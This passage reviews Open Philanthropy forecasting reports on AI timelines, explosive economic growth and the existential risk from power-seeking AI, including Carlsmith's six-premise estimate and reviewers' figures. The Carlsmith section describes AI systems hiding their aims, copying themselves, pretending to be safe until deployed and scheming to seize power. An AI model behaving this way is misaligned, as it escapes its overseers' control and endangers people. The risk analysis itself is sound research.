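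Cotra chose a slower rate of progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a benchmark such as image recognition, but can't measure progress on a transformative task that no model has yet performed. Such a task might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to change this assumption, and some to think that progress would be faster than she assumed.

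Another simplification made Cotra's dates later. Her model did not shift probability towards shorter horizons over time, though she wrote that a more accurate one would. She thought researchers would get better at shortening horizons, so that a horizon of a few minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

On 2 August 2022 she published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. One reason was that she now set a lower bar for transformative AI, since AI that could automate AI research might be enough to bring about the rest. She also thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be sufficient. Even a modest shift of weight between the short- and medium-horizon anchors can move the date by years, because their medians differ by a factor of 3,000. In the simplified arithmetic above, the affordable computation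 grows only about 45-fold between 2040 and 2050.

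## The reports on priors and explosive growth, 2020–2021

Cotra's forecast is only as reliable as her guesses about neural networks. Two of her colleagues, Roodman and Davidson, approached transformative AI without studying AI systems. Roodman examined 12,000 years of economic growth. Davidson wrote one report that treats each year of AI research as a failed attempt, and another on whether AI could make the world economy grow ten times faster.

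### Growth that speeds up with size

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, worked with estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, he put it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, and at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took millennia. Exponential growth, which doubles output at regular intervals, fits this record badly. An equation in which bigger economies grow faster fits much better:

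dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the rate rises with output. Integrating from today's output, Y₀, gives

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = Y₀^(−b)/(ab), when Y must be infinite. Today's growth rate, g, equals aY₀^b, so this happens after 1/(bg) years.

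Roodman estimated b at 0.55, which means an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast. If output follows the equation from 2019, starting at the average growth rate of the previous two decades (about 3.6%), it becomes infinite around 2069.

Roodman's own date was earlier than 2069. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used mathematics from finance to add random shocks to the equation, because events such as plagues and inventions keep growth from following a smooth curve. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. Some exploded by 3000 BCE, and others had not done so by 5000 CE. Starting from the actual output of 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of no explosion was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Much of the gap between 2047 and 2069 arises because the long-run trend implies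 that the world should already have been growing at about 7% a year in 2019, twice the actual rate.

The equation has some support in economic theory, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three, there are in effect two copies of the economy and output doubles. If technology doubles as well, each copy produces twice as much, so output is 4. Investment is now four times as large and adds four units to each input, taking it from 2 to 6. Output becomes 6 × 6, or 36, so it grows fourfold in one generation and ninefold in the next. Standard growth models avoid this result because they treat technology as improving at a steady rate for reasons outside the model.

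A similar forecast had already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted this kind of equation to world population and predicted, apparently tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman also found problems in his own model. He fitted it to only the data before each observation, then compared its predictions with that observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four observations since 1990 were low. The model therefore failed to predict both the industrial revolution and the steadier growth of recent decades.

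Roodman did not expect infinite output. His equation leaves out the time inventions take to spread and the natural resources that economic activity uses up. When he added a stock of such resources, simulated output shot up and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy is unstable in the long run and might either boom or crash, with AI the most plausible cause of a boom.

### Counting years without success

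Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) would seem to someone who knew almost nothing about AI except when the research began, that it had not yet succeeded, and roughly how often comparable research goals succeed. The introduction reprinted in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and dates the start of the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College.

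Davidson adapted the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance of an event from its past record. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. The first attempt therefore has a 50% chance, which is absurdly high for the first year of AI research. The generalised rule replaces the 2 with 1/p, where p is the probability the forecaster chooses for the first attempt.

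Suppose p is 1/300 and each calendar year counts as one trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the next year's chance of failure was 363/364. The following year's was 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 for the sixteenth year. Multiplying these sixteen fractions gives 363/379, because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

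| First-trial probability | Success by 2036 | Success by 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 48% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 27% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 14% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 5% |

The result depends heavily on p and very little on the history of AI. With p at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the probability by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the judgement about which other research goals resemble AI.

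Besides calendar years, Davidson considered counting trials in researcher-years or in the computation used to develop AI. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. Counting researcher-years can raise the probability because research may be speeding up. If the number of AI researchers had grown by 5% a year since 1956 and kept growing at that rate, they would do more work between 2020 and 2036 than in the previous 64 years.

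Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explained the method with diagrams. A reader of the LessWrong version called the method useless, arguing that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability would help predict later trials. The objection is reasonable, since nobody in 1956 made a single attempt at general intelligence that could have succeeded or failed. But the method was meant to give people a starting point to revise once they look at AI itself. With a prior of 8%, modest favourable evidence would justify Karnofsky's 2016 figure of at least 10%, whereas a prior of 1% would require much more.

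### How AI could restart accelerating growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (June 2021), Davidson examined whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's dates. Cotra had described transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year, so it could not arrive this century if growth were sure to stay near 3% until 2100. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under three years.

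He had to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while growth in world output has sped up over 10,000 years. He argued that until about 1880, better ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families in developed countries began to have fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. The number of researchers kept growing, but ideas became harder to find, and these two effects roughly cancelled out.

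AI that could replace human workers would restore the missing link, because companies can turn output into more AI workers. As a simplified example, suppose each AI worker produces half its cost every year, and owners spend a fifth of the output on more AI workers. The AI workforce then grows by 10% a year. If better ideas triple what a worker produces relative to its cost, the workforce grows by 30% a year, and the larger workforce finds more ideas. Davidson found that, with realistic assumptions, this feedback is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

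Davidson's explanation limits what can be inferred about AI from Roodman's curve. The curve describes an economy in which more output leads to more workers. That stopped being true in the late nineteenth century, and AI might make it true again. The curve can therefore suggest what would happen once AI replaced human labour, but not when AI will be able to do so. Roodman's median of 2047 is therefore not independent support for Cotra's 2050, although the two dates are close.

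Davidson also corrected the curve for the slow growth of recent decades. He divided history into periods in which output grew by a factor of 1.6, and measured how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. Starting from the current growth rate, he then drew future changes at random from the historical ones, giving more weight to recent periods. Even without allowing for the end of population feedback, this moved the median date for explosive growth from 2043 to 2093 and gave a 15% chance that it would never happen.

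### How Davidson reached 30%

In the main text, Davidson claimed only that explosive growth had more than a 10% chance this century. An appendix explains how he reached his own estimate of about 30%. The appendix uses the idea of a virtual worker, an AI that can do anything a top-quality person could do in a remote job.

| Question | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Will developers build a virtual worker by 2080? | 45% |
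| If so, would it tend to cause explosive growth? | 80% |
| If so, would growth escape unforeseen bottlenecks? | 75% |
| All three | 27% |

Another percentage point comes from a 2% chance of explosive growth without a virtual worker, for example by emulating human brains on computers. Davidson rounded the result to 30%, but wrote that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%. He put the chance that growth would stay near or below the bottom of its recent range as population growth slowed at about 40%.

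He based the 45% on Cotra's framework, which he weighted at 70%, and on surveys of AI researchers and his own report on priors, which he weighted at about 15% each. He read her framework as giving a 50% chance by 2080, closer to her conservative version than to her best guess of 70%. If he had used her best guess, the three steps would have given about 35% instead of 27%. His final estimate cannot be used to check her forecast, because most of its first step comes from her framework. The report tests her forecast only in its argument that economic theory gives no strong reason to rule it out.

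### Objections, replies and reviews

The most serious economic objection concerns bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion and two co-authors had shown in 2017 that a single essential task that nobody can automate or improve much could hold back the whole economy. As machines made food cheap, for example, farming shrank to a few per cent of output in rich countries, and further improvements in it now add little to overall growth. AI might do the same to legal advice or programming, leaving people to spend most of their money on whatever remains scarce. Davidson accepted that a few such tasks could prevent explosive growth despite very widespread automation. He replied that AI might eventually do every essential task, that companies might reorganise work to avoid the others, and that growth could rise for a time even without full automation.

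Regulation, mining, physical experiments and people's reluctance to change could also slow growth. Davidson answered that one country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough, but this would be true only after a delay. If a country with a tenth of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would take more than nine years to make up half the world economy, and world growth would then be about 16%. Davidson also noted that large economies had already grown by 10% a year, though he acknowledged that they did so by catching up with richer ones. His 25% chance that a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth is the least supported number in the calculation, because he had done very little research on the question.

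Another weakness is the historical data. Estimates of ancient output are so uncertain that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BCE and 1500. If growth jumped only once, around the industrial revolution, the long record offers less reason to expect another acceleration. Ben Garfinkel, who studied the question at greater length, disagreed with Davidson about whether the data show acceleration before the industrial revolution. Roodman had scaled the early figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty, which moved his median only to 2043 or 2050. Fitting the model to world population instead of output moved the median to 2175, so the choice of measure affects the forecast far more than errors of that size.

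Davidson also cited a study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that had been isolated from each other since about 10,000 BCE. By 1500, the regions' ranking by level of technology exactly matched their ranking by starting population. Chance alone would produce a perfect match one time in 120. This supports the view that more people produce more ideas, but five cases cannot rule out other causes, such as larger regions having more useful plants and animals.

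Experts surveyed about long-run growth were far more sceptical, although few people specialise in forecasting it. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert was 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. He noted that the survey had not mentioned AI or shown the experts the longer history, and that they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. These are reasons to trust the survey less, but they are not evidence that better-informed experts would agree with him. He listed why experts disagree as a question for further research.

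Open Philanthropy linked to eight reviews of the report. In *Comments from reviewer*, an economist who had spent about seven hours on the material agreed that there was some chance of AI-driven explosive growth, but doubted that it would last. Another reviewer thought 30% growth was very unlikely, and objected to the argument that because growth had already increased tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could do so again. That ratio depends on a poorly known ancient growth rate. History reliably shows only an increase of about three percentage points.

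Davidson conceded part of this, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%. He also suggested that output could rise a hundredfold without new kinds of infrastructure if AI let everyone consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year. But some of what rich people buy, such as houses in the best locations, is valuable partly because few people can have it, which weakens his example.

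### The debate since 2021

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2023. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, they found that standard growth models "generically predict super-exponential growth" if AI can suitably substitute for human labour. The newsletter also quotes a 2014 paper by the economists John Fernald and Charles Jones, who wrote that growth rates "could explode" if capital replaced labour entirely. The conclusion therefore predates Open Philanthropy's reports. Davidson put a probability on it and examined the objections in detail.

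Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* treats both reports as useful thought experiments with limited methods. It quotes the historian Ian Morris, who pointed out that even ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would make the economy about 30 times larger in a century. He doubted that the world had the resources for a scaled-up version of the present economy. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate on the subject, Besiroglu had to explain why AI would differ from electricity and computers, which transformed daily life while American growth stayed at around 2% a year. He answered that if AI became a suitable substitute for human labour, growth could speed up substantially, "at least for a while".

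In 2026 the sceptical case still relied on bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%. The author expected changes of this size to take a few decades, partly because organisations and politics adapt slowly. Spread over 20 years, a 19% gain adds less than one percentage point to annual growth.

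A standard formula shows how such a small figure can arise. If AI makes a share s of the economy's inputs unlimited and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily the economy can substitute one input for another. When s is one half, output rises by 19% if σ is 0.2, doubles if σ is 0.5, and grows sixteenfold if σ is 0.8. The same technology can therefore have a modest or an enormous effect, depending on a quantity that economists would have to estimate for conditions that have never existed.

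The formula also assumes that the other half of the inputs stays fixed, so it leaves out the feedback behind Davidson's forecast. He expected virtual workers to develop capable robots quickly, which would let AI take over physical work too. If they do, the bottleneck that limits the gain to 19% disappears. If robots take decades to develop and build, or if people insist on human workers for enough important jobs, the sceptics' figure is a better guide to AI's effect on growth.

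## The report on power-seeking AI, 2021

Cotra, Roodman and Davidson estimated when transformative AI might arrive and how much it might change the economy, but not how likely it was to cause a disaster. Carlsmith (2021) estimated that risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written in April 2021. He gave a probability that by 2070 AI systems would take power from people and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

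His argument resembles the one the Singularity Institute made in 2010, but it does not require an AI that rapidly improves itself or a single system that comes to dominate the world. He also assigns a probability to every step.

### Why an AI system might seek power

Carlsmith was concerned with systems that have three properties, which he abbreviated as APS:

- Advanced: the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
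- Planning: it uses a model of the world to choose and carry out actions that serve its objectives.
- Strategically aware: its model is good enough to predict what would happen if it gained or lost power over people, for example if they tried to switch it off.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves, but it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not count as planning unless it chose the text to promote an objective of its own. Several programs can together form an APS system even if none would qualify alone. For example, one might propose strategies for a company while others predict the effect on earnings and check that the strategies are legal.

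Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour misaligned if its designers did not intend it and it results from the system's objectives rather than from incompetence. An employee who steals from the company is misaligned in this sense, unlike one who gives a bad presentation. Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. In Carlsmith's example, an AI managing an electricity grid supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This harms the other town, but engineers can fix the fault because the system does not resist them. A system that hid its aims or copied itself to other computers would be much harder to stop.

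Like Omohundro, he expected gaining power to help with most goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. One piece of evidence came from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded one team only for staying hidden and the other only for finding them, yet the hiders learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This is weak evidence about real products, since the game was very simple and OpenAI was not trying to discourage such behaviour.

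Some critics pointed out that many intelligent people do not pursue power. Carlsmith answered that doing so usually takes too much effort. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He also thought it would be hard to train systems never to consider seizing power, even when it would serve their objectives, because they would have to keep ignoring a useful option they could recognise. Still, he named instrumental convergence among the parts of his argument most likely to mislead.

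### The six premises

Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, to hold by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
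| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his probability for timelines partly on the other Open Philanthropy reports. He cited Cotra's model, which gave transformative AI more than a 65% chance by 2070, so an error in her forecast could affect his too. His main doubt about the incentives premise was that collections of specialised programs might do the work without any system that plans strategically. The later spread of language-model agents supports the premise, although an agent that books flights falls well short of his definition of an APS system.

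He found it hard to judge how difficult alignment would be. He expected developers to catch many problems in testing, and thought that training could discourage any power-seeking they could observe. But a system might pretend to be safe until it was deployed, or a company might release a risky system to keep up with competitors. He expected smaller accidents to give people some warning before damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thought people might regain control even after damage on that scale. Nuclear accidents, for example, had led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power.

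The total of about 5% was unstable. When Carlsmith put in low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. A wide range is hard to avoid when multiplying six probabilities. If all six premises had the same probability, 46% for each would give a total of 1%, 61% would give 5%, and 86% would give 40%.

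In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He did not publish new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell which had changed. This weakens the report, whose main advantage over an essay was that readers could see where each number came from.

An appendix shortens the argument to three premises. Carlsmith assigned 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a catastrophe caused by the deployed systems, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the long version's 5.1%. This agreement does little to confirm the longer calculation, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. The lower total is also slightly suspicious, because the short version does not require strong incentives and so its total should be at least as high as the long version's.

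### The multiple stage fallacy

The multiple stage fallacy is Yudkowsky's name for reaching a falsely low probability by splitting an event into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. Carlsmith discussed this danger in the report, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith had not done enough to avoid it.

As with the cryonics estimates, multiplying the probabilities is legitimate, but the chain can leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith acknowledged that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He called his total a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases.

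Another mistake is to forget what the earlier steps would reveal about the world. Suppose that society is either careful or careless about AI, with equal probability, and that three things must go wrong for a disaster to happen. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong in a careless society and 10% in a careful one. Considered separately, each has a 50% chance, so a forecaster who multiplies those figures gets 12.5%. The correct probability is

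0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Each failure is evidence that society is careless, so the forecaster should assign a higher probability to the next one. Multiplication gives the same answer if the forecaster uses 50% for the first failure, 82% for the second given the first, and 89% for the third given the first two. Forecasters often avoid probabilities that high because they sound overconfident.

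Small adjustments have a large effect on the total. Adding 15 percentage points to each of Carlsmith's premises, with the last capped at 100%, gives

80% × 95% × 55% × 80% × 55% × 100% = 18%

Subtracting 15 points from each probability gives 0.8%. The calculation therefore magnifies both excessive caution and excessive alarm, and readers cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which error a forecaster has made.

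In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% on every step. Multiplying six such steps gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, so Soares worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided up the argument. However, the six-step format does not force such a low total, since other people who used it reached totals as high as 65%.

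Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version, which multiply to about 77%. When he quickly assigned probabilities to all six premises, they multiplied to 69%, and he took the gap as a sign that he had made the same mistake himself. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%.

Carlsmith replied that some events do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark attacks. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, and that three premises were close to the minimum here: AI has to arrive, controlling it has to be hard, and people have to fail. He accepted that the premises might be more closely connected than his numbers implied. He was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because a world that had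 already suffered a trillion dollars of damage might be likely to lose control altogether. To bring the total to 10% by changing that probability alone, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78%.

### Whether survival needs many things to go right

Soares also thought that Carlsmith had listed conditions for the wrong outcome. In the report, humanity loses power only if many things all go wrong. Soares suggested listing instead what must go right for humanity to survive: perhaps it must have at least 20 years to prepare, controlling AI must turn out to be fairly easy, and researchers must take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Soares did not endorse those numbers, but he thought forecasters should work through both versions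 and explain why the answers differ.

Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival needed all three. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still be lucky, or the problem might be easy enough for a mediocre research community to solve. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving whenever at least one requirement failed, its overall chance would rise from 22.5% to 38%.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, compared the problem to a board game in which good players look for a position from which they can expect to win. For AI, that position would be a stable state in which nobody would deploy a dangerous system. He thought that picturing one system seizing power made readers forget how many companies and governments would have to avoid the same mistake. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, there would be a 64% chance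 that at least one of them would do so.

Carlsmith objected that aiming for a good future in general would bring in other dangers, such as people misusing AI that worked as intended. But he agreed the report could have said more about the need to reach a state where nobody deploys dangerous systems. Lifland maintained that forecasters still had to ask which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

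Lists of possible disasters can also mislead. The EA Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which slightly exaggerating the probability of each of several routes to an event inflates the total. If the risk from each of the 20 developers is really 2%, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 64% to 33%. The risks are also not independent, because developers share techniques and can learn from each other's accidents. Soares's advice to work through both versions seems the best protection, since doing so exposes a bias in either one.

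Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how quickly AI would become dangerous and how governments would react, which they could not settle through arithmetic or by dividing the argument differently. Soares thought an AI able to cause a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so people might never get to learn from a disaster of that size. He also expected governments to waste any warning, as he believed they had after COVID-19 by failing to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as much smaller disasters that had changed policy. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans, and even to threats to bomb countries that built large computing clusters.

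### The named reviewers

Open Philanthropy published reviews by twelve people, two of them anonymous. The reviewers' questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, acknowledged that the claims were imprecise and asked only for rough probabilities. The table leaves out the premises about incentives and catastrophe. For Soares, it combines his figures from the six-premise version with his total from the shorter one.

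| Reviewer | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 90% | 95% | 95% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
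| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% (unclear) | None given | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The median of the reviewers' overall estimates was about 3%, not far from Carlsmith's 5%, but the highest was nearly four million times the lowest. David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but would be very dangerous if they were hard to align. The engineer expected them to arrive but thought that warnings and corrections would probably prevent a major failure.

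Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised effective altruists' publishing habits, argued that Carlsmith's estimate was far too high. He wanted a clearer account of planning and strategic awareness, and a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence. He also doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. His overall estimate is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 400 to that gap, and disempowerment contributes a factor of 80.

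Thorstad later raised five challenges, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, to mathematical results that some researchers had used to support the argument. The results include one by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. This criticism weakens the formal support for instrumental convergence, but Carlsmith's report depends mainly on an informal argument that power is useful, and refers to Turner's work only as a formal version of a similar idea. Thorstad is right that a plausible story about power does not show that real systems will seek it. But doubts about an argument do not by themselves justify a figure as low as 0.1%, which also requires good evidence that alignment will not be much harder.

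### The superforecasters

Many of the named reviewers had already thought or written about AI risk, so Open Philanthropy also sought a review by superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for the review. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed.

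Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They gave their first answers separately in September 2022, and their median estimate of the total risk was 0.3%. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | First superforecaster median | May 2023 median |
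|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total risk by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the rest. Their May medians imply about a 10% chance of a misaligned AI causing a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagreed with him mainly about whether people would recover from such a disaster, but also about whether losing power permanently would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regarded the second question as largely one of ethics, on which he had less reason to defer to forecasters.

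In a survey question about the multiple stage fallacy, the superforecasters were asked whether multiplying the probabilities of their premises gave a very different figure from a direct estimate and, if so, in which direction. The numbers they submitted suggest that the problem was serious for a few but not for most. More than half gave a total that roughly matched the product of their premises' probabilities. However, one gave a total of 5% when the product was about 0.007%, and another gave 15% when the product was 0.4%. There was a smaller discrepancy in the other direction, with a total of 12% and a product of 16%.

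The group's median estimates from May multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of its median estimate for the total. This gap doesn't prove the fallacy, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of everyone's products even if each person calculates correctly.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence, which they gave a 12% chance of existing by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070. If it did exist by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Their forecast for APS systems by 2070 was 80%, twice their figure for artificial general intelligence. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ, so both figures could be right, but he questioned whether the difference justified so large a gap.

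### What the disagreement means for the method

Other forecasters disagreed just as widely without using the six premises. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a post by a forecasting group that included Lifland, asked why the group gave 25% when forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, gave between 2% and 2.5%. So the format was probably not the main reason the reviewers' totals varied so much. It was useful because it showed where people disagreed. Without it, nobody would have known that the superforecasters shared much of Carlsmith's worry about serious accidents.

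But the reviewers still disagreed, and the format gives no reason to treat 5% as a measured risk. Loose definitions made some answers hard to interpret. The anonymous computer scientist gave the catastrophe premise far less than 0.1%, possibly because they misunderstood it. No one can yet check most of these probabilities against events, as they can with a weather forecaster's. A policymaker could reasonably use the reviews to decide which questions need research, such as whether people could regain control after a major failure. Treating the median as reliable would hide the reviewers' disagreement.

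Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters' answers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their track records were less reassuring on questions about the distant future, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk was lower. He accepted that he had to lower it at least slightly, since higher numbers from them would have made him more confident.

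Carlsmith has since conceded that general arguments for AI risk, including his 2021 report to some extent, include too little about how an AI's motives fit together and what it would lose by seeking power. Critics had long complained that the report did not compare what an AI would gain and lose from a takeover. A system that expected people to catch it might do better by cooperating. The report describes how misaligned systems might behave well until conditions favoured them, but gives no separate probability that those conditions would arise. Carlsmith tried to deal with motives more carefully in a later report on scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims to gain power later.

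In November 2025 Carlsmith announced that he had left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked full-time since early 2019, and would join Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In the 2021 report he had warned readers that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

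## The "most important century" series, 2021

The reports ran to hundreds of pages on neural networks, growth equations and Laplace's rule, and few people outside the field were going to read them. On 13 July 2021 Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, started a blog called Cold Takes, and over the next few months he used it to combine the reports into a single argument for general readers.

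In the outline of Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series*, Karnofsky claimed there is a good chance that this century people will develop technology that ends their own role as the main force in world events, and that whatever takes over will fill the galaxy with stable civilisations for billions of years. He thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. He wrote that he wanted either to draw attention to the possibility or to give people a chance to change his mind.

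### The steps of the argument

Karnofsky began with the distant future in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. If people eventually spread through the galaxy, and no other species has yet done so, then everyone alive today belongs to a tiny sliver of time near the beginning, even if the expansion starts 100,000 years from now. In later posts, Karnofsky used the idea of digital people, conscious beings made of software, to show how strange and durable such a civilisation might be. Whoever controlled the digital people's virtual world could abolish disease or make their own power permanent. This part of the argument is not based on an Open Philanthropy report.

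In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposed that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. Growth must therefore slow down, collapse, or speed up and reach its limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years.

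Some readers objected that people could keep improving their lives without using more materials, and Karnofsky replied in a follow-up post, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Others asked why a limit thousands of years away should concern anyone now. This objection is harder to answer, because the calculation allows about 80 more centuries of ordinary growth. The calculation shows that the present is unusual in the long run, but not that anything will change by 2100.

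Karnofsky argued that AI could bring the change forward, specifically AI he called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He replaced the growth models with a cartoon in which eight people each have an idea that raises the food supply by half. Eight units of food become 205 (8 × 1.5⁸), which feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. AI systems that produce ideas could restart this loop, as Davidson had argued at length.

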